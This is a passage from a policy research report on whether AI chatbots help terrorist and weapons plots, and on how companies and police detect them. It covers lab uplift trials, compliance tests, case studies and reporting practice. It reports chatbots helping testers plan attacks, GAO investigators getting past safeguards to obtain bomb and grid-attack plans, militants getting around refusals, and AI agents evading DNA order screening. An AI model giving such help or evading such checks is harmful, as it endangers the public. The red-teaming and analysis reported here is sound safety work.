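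| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | 11% | 23% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 7% | 25% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 23% | 25% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear (obtaining and smuggling material only) | 8% | 14% | 17% | No |

The figures for real chemical, biological and radiological cases come from START's POICN database, and the nuclear figure comes from 23 known thefts or transfers of dangerous material. The comparison is rough because real plots can end when the police step in or the plotters change their minds, while the experts were guessing what would happen to a written plan. The radiological plans could also easily exceed the real rate, because only three of 42 real plots had led to an attack.

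For biological plans, the operational experts' estimate was more than three times the technical experts'. A plan that impresses a terrorism expert may contain mistakes that only a biologist would spot. This is a reason to be cautious about any test in which non-specialists judge whether an AI system's advice would work.

Amazon retrained the model to resist these uses and improved its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the researchers' thresholds.

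### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a group called Active Site on a randomised trial to find out whether this knowledge would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

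*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Seventy-six had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available towards the end.

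Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

The AI group did slightly better on other measures. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest disadvantage and a substantial benefit. The AI group also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

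The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also needed fewer attempts and finished about six days earlier on average. Part of that time saving reflects the AI group's higher success rate, because the calculation counts people who never finished as having taken the full eight weeks. Hong and colleagues found no significant time saving on the other tasks.

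Saving six days would make little difference to a long project. At the invented detection hazard of 0.3 a month used in the models, it would raise a ten-month project's chance of escaping detection from 5.0% to 5.3%. Ten such savings would raise it to 9%. AI would have to save time on many tasks, or on those most exposed to detection, to change that chance much.

### Bad advice or lack of practice

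The novices may have done poorly in the laboratory because they lacked practice, in which case better answers from newer AI would not help them much. But if they failed because the AI's answers were wrong, better models could make a large difference.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence that wrong answers were an important part of the problem. They worked with a team from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND to study the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work.

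But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, both right and wrong. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The 12 who succeeded were therefore 41% of those with a workable approach, compared with 21% of the 56. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions better.

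*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026), a separate article for SecureBio, argues that inexperience is weak protection because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The reanalysis only partly supports this, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed, even though someone else had equipped the laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

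EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found newer models getting better at biology questions but still struggling to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. The institute tested the models alone, so the result doesn't show how much they would help a person.

By December 2026 the models in the Active Site trial were well over a year old and several generations behind the best available, so its results are better evidence of what a novice could do with AI in 2025 than of what one could do now. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running new trials, ideally every six months, and starting studies of experts. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

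### Purchases, contacts and the risk of discovery

The trials provide very little information about how many orders a plotter would place or how many people he would ask for help.

Participants in the Active Site trial did not have to buy anything, because they could request materials from a stocked laboratory. The researchers also blocked email and messaging for both groups and did not let anyone post questions on forums. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of AI, but it stopped participants from asking other people for help, which is the behaviour that matters most for detection. The trial therefore cannot show how often people would use AI instead of asking someone else.

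The requests for materials are the trial's closest equivalent to real purchases. The AI group made its first requests sooner but was no more likely to request the right things. Participants lost nothing by making extra requests, but in a real weapons project each one could mean another order for a supplier to notice. An AI system that gave quick but unreliable advice could therefore shorten the project while adding detectable steps.

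Gupta and colleagues came closest to measuring detectability. They asked the operational experts to estimate the chance that security forces would stop the plot during each phase of a plan. These estimates fit the step model if the experts assumed the plot had survived every earlier phase. The published guidelines include the instruction to assume this for the technical experts but not for the operational ones.

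Gupta and colleagues also do not discuss these estimates separately. They report that AI improved some revised chemical plans on operational measures, a category that includes both the risk of interdiction and the chance of carrying out the non-scientific work. They also test for a material improvement one phase at a time, so they could miss a small improvement spread over the whole project.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has five phases and a 20% risk of interdiction in each. The chance of getting through all five is 33%. If AI cut the risk in one phase by ten percentage points, that could count as a material change, although the overall chance would rise only to 37%. If AI cut the risk by nine points in every phase, no single change would be large enough to count as material, yet the overall chance would rise to 56%.

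The experts were also guessing from written plans, so they could not see whether a seller would hesitate over an order or a relative would notice a change in behaviour. Their estimates might still be useful for comparing plans, but anyone using them as detection rates would first need to check them against real cases.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert in a test of evading DNA order screening. This result bears on detection more directly than a high score on a biology exam, but it covers only one safeguard and none of the other ways a plotter might be discovered.

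A better trial could give groups with and without AI the same harmless project and let them buy materials from cooperating suppliers. Researchers could count the orders, failed tests and requests for help, and ask the suppliers which customers they would have reported. The group with AI might finish sooner but place just as many strange orders, or it might avoid the one request for help that would have exposed the project, and existing trials cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

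### Tests of whether chatbots comply

Most AI products people use have safeguards, so researchers have also tested whether chatbots will help someone who seems to be planning violence. The testers pose as attackers and judge the answers, with no comparison group.

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots with fake accounts, some in the names of 13-year-old boys. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that the testers analysed 720 responses and that eight of the ten chatbots helped more than half the time. Only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. The results are less relevant to long weapons projects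 because many of these attacks would need a gun rather than months of technical work.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) covers a wider range of weapons. The London-based non-profit sent almost 2,500 requests to 27 models and judged that about a third of the responses gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused about 80% of requests on explosives, but only about a third of those on improvised chemical weapons. Tech Against Terrorism calls the help the models gave "uplift", but it graded the answers and did not measure whether a person did better with them.

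Two of the models were open-weight models with their safety controls removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. A plotter who runs such a model avoids most refusals but can still get wrong answers.

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to get whole attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that two of the four produced plans for a car bomb and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electricity grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The investigators had to get past safeguards on every platform. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

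FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) adds that the experts confirmed the explosives would detonate. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Anthropic said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail.

### Why a compliant answer is not a weapon

A workable plan is important to a weapons project, but the plotter still has to obtain the materials and do the work. The Active Site trial shows how hard that work can be. Its participants had AI without the usual filters, a stocked laboratory and no fear of the police, yet 73 of the 77 did not complete the core tasks. Making a virus is much harder than making most bombs, so a plotter making a simpler weapon might well do better.

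GAO stresses the speed of the chatbots, which it found combined existing information into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO did not measure the time saved, because it tried each platform once and had no team working from web searches alone. Even if the saving is real, it comes mostly at the start of a project, when detection is less likely. In the earlier invented example, six months of reading came before four riskier months of buying and testing. Removing the reading would raise the chance of escaping detection only from 5% to 9%.

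A usable plan could still increase the danger by encouraging someone to start who otherwise never would have. In Kaplan's queueing model, additional plots also take up investigators' time and make other plots harder to find. Neither the uplift trials nor the compliance tests measured whether a plan encourages people to start, because the researchers chose the participants and told them what to attempt.

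Refusals may help detection even when they do not stop the plotter. GAO's requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, and in some cases these removed information or suspended accounts. FedScoop reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of the requests and found that about a third led to refusals and another third to safer suggestions. Each of these responses was a possible warning, but the police would hear of it only if the company recognised the danger and reported it. A chatbot that complied at once would answer the plotter sooner and leave the company fewer chances to notice him.

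## Attack plots since 2025 in which AI was used, and how they were discovered

*US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) described federal investigators who pretended to plan attacks. Real attackers have also used chatbots, and their cases can show what they asked for, whether the answers made much difference, and whether the conversations helped anyone stop them.

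In July 2025 there was little evidence of AI being used in attack plots. Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, knew of one person who had discussed a planned attack with a chatbot. That was Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021, hoping to kill Queen Elizabeth II. LADbible's *Security expert issues chilling warning over how AI could be used* quotes Hall as saying that the lack of AI-enabled attacks could suggest "the whole issue is overblown". Fifteen months later, ICCT had identified at least eleven plots involving AI since the start of 2025 in Europe and North America alone.

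### The plots on ICCT's list

The ICCT review by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots gave some support. It covers only operational use, meaning help with preparing an attack, and leaves out the widespread use of AI to make propaganda.

Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the planning but gave few details, so the alleged use could be anything from bomb-making advice to help with a manifesto.

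Like other lists of plots, this one omits those that people quietly abandoned, as well as any in which nobody disclosed the use of AI. The share of listed plots that police stopped is therefore a poor estimate of how often they detect AI-assisted plots. That share would also be hard to compare with the share for other plots, because some of those plotters may have used chatbots without anyone mentioning it.

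The eleven known cases are still a small minority of attacks and plots. If attacks and plots in the EU continued at the 2025 rate of 45 a year, there would have been about 80 between January 2025 and October 2026. The known cases would be about 13% of that total if all of them had taken place in the EU, but some did not. The true share of plots involving AI is probably higher, because chatbots have hundreds of millions of users and plotters presumably use them for ordinary things too. Growth in the number of known cases may partly reflect the growing popularity of chatbots, and isn't by itself evidence that AI made any plot easier.

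Broekaert and Webber examined a similar set of cases in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025). According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), they found that plotters used AI to learn, research and plan faster, to visualise scenarios, and to get interactive, step-by-step guidance. A search engine can also speed up much of the learning, research and planning, but interactive guidance lets a plotter describe his own problem and ask what to do next, for which he would otherwise need an experienced person. This list of uses doesn't show how often the guidance was correct.

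In one of the French cases, a 17-year-old student in Sarthe sought information on explosives from ChatGPT, according to the OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's database of AI incidents. Police arrested him before any attack. He and his lawyer said that ChatGPT had influenced his radicalisation as well as his planning, though a defendant has a reason to shift some of the blame.

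So far the cases fit the CSIS brief's expectation that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". AI's contribution is clearer in three attacks that were carried out.

### Las Vegas, Pirkkala and Delhi

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured several people. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* says he had used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives and tactics. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings.

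ChatGPT may well have saved him some time, but he had rented the truck only four days before the attack, so there was little detection risk to reduce. At the invented detection hazard of 0.3 a month, a four-day project has a 96% chance of escaping detection, and halving its length would raise that only to 98%. The saving could have mattered more if he had spent months planning before he rented the truck. His use of ChatGPT looks most like a quicker web search, and it is hard to say that it replaced a person, since he was a special forces soldier with years of military training.

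In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. The Irish Examiner reports that he allegedly used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan. The chatbot may also have taken the place of someone who would have challenged the idea of an attack. He needed only a knife, so there was no weapons project for the chatbot to shorten.

He allegedly shared the manifesto in WhatsApp groups and recorded the attack on Snapchat (Cook, 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*). He wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". He seems to have wanted an audience, and using a chatbot did not change that. If he shared the manifesto before the attack, other people had a chance to report him.

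The car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people, is more relevant because it followed a large weapons project. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that the al-Qaeda-aligned cell responsible had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making.

The cell had several members, including doctors, and Indian police said they had seized about 2,900 kilograms of bomb-making material before the explosion. Their investigation had started in October with threatening posters in Kashmir. Police traced the men who put up the posters, and those men led police to the rest of the cell. Collecting that much material must have involved many detectable steps, but police found the group through the posters.

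ChatGPT does not seem to have replaced anyone in the Delhi cell, since people still had to buy, move and store the material and drive the car. It is unclear whether it saved time, because research is only one part of such a project and the finding doesn't show which answers the cell used. The driver was a member who had escaped the arrests, and some officials suspected that he set off the bomb in a panic. If so, police pressure brought the attack forward, as it did in Tokyo in 1995, but also kept the cell from using most of its material.

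None of the three cases shows that AI made anyone capable of an attack who wasn't already. It remains possible, since nobody knows what each attacker would have done without a chatbot.

### What Boko Haram's former members described

An organised group can use AI very differently from a lone attacker. In July 2026, Juelich of the University of Cambridge published a study of the two main factions of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. The factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival, JAS. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members.

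They told her that both factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to design explosive devices, identify captured equipment, fix weapons and review attacks that had gone wrong. Some said AI had led to more powerful bombs. One said the group had learned from AI to send 20 fighters on some missions instead of 200. The tools sometimes refused, but trained users found ways around the refusals or switched accounts.

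The factions' use of AI was more organised than outsiders had expected. AFP's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes Juelich as saying that they had "really institutionalised" AI, with dedicated units. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts these units at five to 20 people. From about 2023, Islamic State supplied ISWAP with training, laptops and paid subscriptions. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent questions to the specialists, who sent back answers.

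Members of the factions thought this arrangement saved them some trial and error. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how ISWAP used AI to work out how to jump defensive trenches on motorcycles, as in a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Even with AI, the fighters still needed a great deal of dangerous practice, and in most countries 18 deaths would have brought the police.

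Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Daily Maverick's *Lake Chad Basin’s remote, vulnerable military bases in terror groups’ crosshairs* (2025) reports that recent ISWAP defectors credited the group's tactical skill partly to at least six trainers whom Islamic State had sent from the Middle East. A former member who saw better-planned attacks after both the trainers and the chatbots arrived could easily misjudge how much AI had contributed.

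The interviews are stronger evidence that the groups used AI than of how well it worked. Members of two rival factions gave similar accounts, and France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) says that Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, thought the accounts supported his findings. Most of the AI use that the members described dates from 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then, though the models have also become much more capable.

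These findings may not apply to policed countries. ISWAP holds territory around Lake Chad, and *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*, published by the South African research institute ISS, estimates that at least 10,000 fishermen enter this territory each year to work. Their livelihoods depend on cooperating with the militants, so they have good reason not to report what they see. The factions could test a bomb or hold a training session without much worry that a neighbour would call the police. They also had captured weapons, which plotters elsewhere would have to buy.

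Boko Haram's use of AI would increase the risk of exposure in a policed country, because it added people instead of replacing them. If each member of an AI team had a 1% chance a month of exposing the project (an invented figure), a team of five would have a 39% chance of exposure over ten months, and a team of 20 would have an 87% chance. The foreign trainers would add more contacts for an intelligence agency to notice. A lone plotter in Cologne or Oslo could work without a team, but would lose the training that helped the factions get past AI refusals.

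Some of the former members said their group had considered mass-casualty weapons, although its use of AI remained conventional. If the group tried to make such weapons, its main obstacle would probably be a lack of skill, as it was for Aum and al-Qaeda. Better AI could therefore matter more where the group operates than in a country where the police are looking for such projects.

### When a conversation leads to the police

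Everything a plotter types into a company's chatbot passes through that company's systems, so the use of AI can itself be detected. In these cases, the authorities or the company found evidence before or after an attack. Some of the people had no known political motive, but their cases show how the reporting works.

| Case | What the user discussed or used AI for | How the authorities first learned of the danger |
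| --- | --- | --- |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosives and tactics | The explosion |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | A manifesto and a plan | Apparently the stabbing |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Research on bomb-making | Posters, some weeks before the explosion |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Gun violence | No report from OpenAI until after the shooting |
| Strasbourg, April 2026 | How to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent | An FBI alert about the conversation |
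| São Gabriel da Palha, Brazil, June 2026 | Killing his son and attacking public places | OpenAI's report to the FBI |
| Florida, August 2026 | Killing his former girlfriend | OpenAI's report to the FBI |

The last three people came to police attention because they had written about wanting to kill, which in START's terms is a stated intent. A chatbot gives people another place to confide, and the company that runs it can report them when a friend might not. Someone who asks only technical questions and hides the reason gives the company much less evidence of intent.

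In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained how the company handles accounts that may have broken its rules (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system first detects the account. Human reviewers then decide whether it broke the rules and whether to refer the matter to the police. The company can close an account without referring it.

OpenAI's threshold for a referral in 2025 was high. It required signs of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to 1130 NewsRadio, a Canadian station. That standard is better suited to catching someone about to commit a shooting than someone working on a long weapons project. A plotter in the first of nine months of work may be dangerous without posing an imminent risk, and may have finished asking the AI questions by the time the risk is imminent.

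OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary writes that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can refer him, and that mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. The new criteria still mention a possible risk of imminent violence. Under them, OpenAI should catch more people who are vague about their plans, but perhaps not many more who are months from carrying them out.

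Other companies have described their systems in less detail. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic uses automated safeguards, a threat intelligence team and outside partners to find and disrupt dangerous activity. Disrupting it may mean only closing an account, which hinders the user but does not identify him to the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

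OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) says that she had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees reviewed her posts. Some of them thought she might become violent and urged the company to tell Canadian police, according to CIPPIC, a public-interest legal clinic at the University of Ottawa. The company decided that she had not shown credible and imminent planning. It closed her account but did not tell anyone outside the company.

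The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. Once the police had published the shooter's name, OpenAI also found that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed. Closing her first account had therefore not kept her off ChatGPT, and she may have learned from the closure that someone had noticed what she wrote.

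A report in June 2025 would have given the police about eight months, which is plenty of time to visit her and ask about guns, and nearly as long as the average plot in Kaplan's data. They could not have charged her with a shooting she hadn't yet planned, and a visit might have led nowhere, but they lost a chance to find out more. Norway's security service missed a similar chance when it left Breivik's name on the customs list.

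O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the same account today. She wrote that two days after a meeting with angry ministers, when she knew the outcome and the reviewers in June had not. A fair judgment of the reviewers' decision would require knowing how many other users wrote similar things that year and never hurt anyone.

### The farmer in Espírito Santo

Four months after the shooting, OpenAI did report a user to the FBI, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. He had spent about two months telling ChatGPT of plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack public places and then kill himself, according to *ChatGPT'ye öyle şeyler yazdı ki, FBI devreye girdi!* (Uçar, 2026), a Turkish account that draws partly on BBC reporting. The FBI contacted the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him on 19 June 2026.

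The head of the state's cybercrime police said the man was angry about child support and had researched dangerous substances, including ricin. Officers found bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope in his home. He had also written that he would become famous in the town if he killed four criminals at a place where people sold drugs.

Barić (2026), in the headline *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik*, credits ChatGPT with preventing the boy's murder. OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) more cautiously describes the arrest as preventing "potential harm". The man denies the accusations. A court released him with an electronic tag after about 54 days in jail and ordered him to stay away from his son and the boy's mother. The inquiry was still open in September.

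It is therefore too early to call this a foiled murder, let alone a foiled poison project. Still, the case shows a complete chain from a chatbot to an arrest in another country, which was missing in Canada. The two users also differed. The farmer named a victim and looked into methods over many weeks, so even the 2025 criteria might have covered him. Comparing the two cases cannot show how much difference OpenAI's new criteria made.

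How quickly a warning reaches police matters for weapons projects. The farmer had been writing for about two months when police arrived. A nine-month project would still have been far from finished, but if AI helped someone finish in six weeks, a two-month delay would be too long. Companies can shorten the delay by reviewing flagged accounts sooner, and governments can do so by agreeing in advance whom to call. O'Leary promised Canada a direct point of contact, which would avoid going through the FBI.

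A similar report led to an arrest in Florida. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), a man had repeatedly given ChatGPT detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. He too made his intention explicit, so the case provides little evidence of whether the system would notice a careful bomb-maker.

### Voluntary reports and legal duties

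The companies make most of these decisions themselves. US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but imposes no comparable general duty to report threats of violence. It does allow a provider to alert the authorities in an emergency if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI therefore didn't need a court order to report the man in Florida, and had no general federal duty to report him.

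The European Union goes further for companies that host users' content. Its Digital Services Act requires them to tell the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Lawmakers had websites and social media in mind, and it is not settled how far the duty covers private conversations with a chatbot.

CIPPIC says that companies in Canada decide for themselves whether to report, and that they face no public accountability or enforceable consequences when they get it wrong. After Tumbler Ridge, Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened new legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats.

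A legal duty to report would make the least careful companies do what the more careful ones already do. It could also make every company report too much, because companies would face a penalty for missing a killer but none for a false alarm. EU rules on explosives precursors raise the same problem, but a shop sees few suspicious orders, whereas a chatbot company handles the conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

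Some proposals would add steps between closing an account and calling the police. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), from ISD, a London-based think tank that studies extremism, recommends ways to intervene beyond refusing requests and closing accounts. It also recommends that companies test how their systems behave in long conversations that gradually escalate. Such tests seem especially relevant to weapons projects, where each question may look harmless until someone reads them together.

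Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, proposes a centre where AI companies and government officials with security clearance could share information about threats. She told the Washington Examiner that different organisations now hold important pieces of information. A company might know that a user asked about poisons, while an intelligence agency knows that he contacted Islamic State. Sharing could make an odd conversation more useful to investigators, much as the existing file on the Cologne suspect made his order of castor seeds more useful.

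### Privacy and false alarms

On 3 April 2026, a French police tactical unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg. He had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or the French domestic intelligence service, according to Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*. The FBI had alerted French police through their portal for illegal online content. Police found no weapon in his home. The prosecutor said the man had a history of psychiatric problems and dropped the case because he had done nothing beyond asking an AI questions.

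The police response can be defended, since officers checked a threat and released someone who had committed no crime. But an armed raid is a frightening way to check on a man who may be ill. People who expect one may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it might have steered towards help. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer similarly objected that conversations with an AI are not proof of a crime on their own. The farmer spent nearly two months in jail before any trial.

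False alarms are hard to avoid because chatbots have so many users. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom are preparing a serious attack. An automated system that flags 90% of those 100 and one in 100,000 of everyone else would be extremely accurate, but it would flag about 5,000 innocent people and only 90 plotters. Fewer than 2% of the flagged users would be dangerous.

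Human review can greatly reduce the number of false reports. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the innocent users and kept 80% of the plotters, the police would receive about 250 false reports and 72 real ones, so more than one report in five would be worth acting on. The reviewers would also wrongly dismiss 18 plotters, any of whom could go on to carry out an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

Real reviewers may do much worse, because a novelist, a worried parent and a plotter can write similar things. Kaplan's queueing model implies that lowering the threshold for referral would improve detection only while investigators could keep up, even if police used AI to sort the reports.

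The best reply to the privacy objection is that police can respond to a report without a raid, for example by checking their files, speaking to a relative or sending someone trained in mental health. Clear rules on what companies report, and published figures on how often the reports prove justified, would also let outsiders judge whether the intrusion is worth it. Without such figures, newspaper readers are more likely to learn of successes like the Florida arrest than of unwelcome visits to innocent people.

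### Where no company sees the conversation

None of this works without a provider to do the reporting. An article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, warns that when people run open models on their own machines, important parts of their early learning may become hard to observe. A legal duty to report would not change this, because the developer of an open-weight model would have nothing to report.

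Because of the gap, the authorities lose only one route to discovery, the additional chance of detection that a company's chatbot would have provided.

Stricter monitoring could widen the gap. Suppose 80% of plotters use a company's chatbot and the company reports 20% of those users to the police, or 16% of all plotters. If the company doubled its reporting rate to 40% but half of the plotters using its chatbot switched to open-weight models, it would still report 16% of all plotters. These figures are invented, and most plotters might not bother to switch. Those who did would probably be more cautious and technically able, and also more likely to finish a long weapons project.

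The known cases mostly involve commercial services such as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that plotters prefer them, because a company can flag its own users, while police may learn of a locally run model only if they examine the right computer. The Boko Haram case is better evidence, because the group's specialists took out paid subscriptions even though they had outside trainers, their own laptops and good reason to avoid American companies.

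## Forecasts and arguments about whether AI will outrun detection

Known plots show only how people used the chatbots of the past two years, so researchers have asked experts to forecast what people could do with better ones. Most of these forecasts are about biological weapons. Forecasters have thought hard about whether AI will help more people learn to make a virus, but much less about whether those people would be detected.

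### What forecasters expect

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants estimated how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how AI might change that likelihood.

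| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with stronger safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards would cancel almost nine tenths of the increase. Only screening is relevant to detection, but the estimate does not separate its effect from that of measures to stop people tricking AI models into answering.

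These numbers should be treated with caution. The median expert rated a good score on a written test as slightly more dangerous than half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus, though the latter would be far more alarming. Most of the panel also expected AI not to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

By contrast, experts overestimated how well novices with AI would do at laboratory work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median virologist predicted that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks and the median superforecaster predicted 16%, but the actual figure was 5%.

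The same 77 people put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and those who answered again after seeing the results lowered it to 0.2%. But AI had already matched the virologists on the test by then, and experts' answers in the earlier survey suggest that the starting figure should have been nearer 1.5%. The two surveys used different panels and questions, but people may also be bad at predicting how a test result would change their minds.

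The forecasters also disagreed widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their definition included laboratory accidents, which counter-terrorism policing would not prevent.

After seeing the trial results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices to complete the core tasks with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Given how far experts misjudged the written test, those figures could easily be too low. If a new trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%.

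### A risk model that leaves detection unchanged

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) comes closer to addressing detection. It models an epidemic started by one to five people. The model multiplies the number of people with enough money and education by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also succeed outside one, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release would kill at least 10,000 people.

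Success outside the laboratory includes getting the materials, setting up a workspace, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Righetti puts the chance of this success at 65% for people with a relevant biology PhD and 26% for everyone else. These figures are guesses informed by loose comparisons with cases such as other terrorist plots and sophisticated robberies.

He then imagines AI that teaches another 10% of science graduates to make influenza and helps them write satisfactory attack plans. He estimates that this would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, with a plausible range of 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

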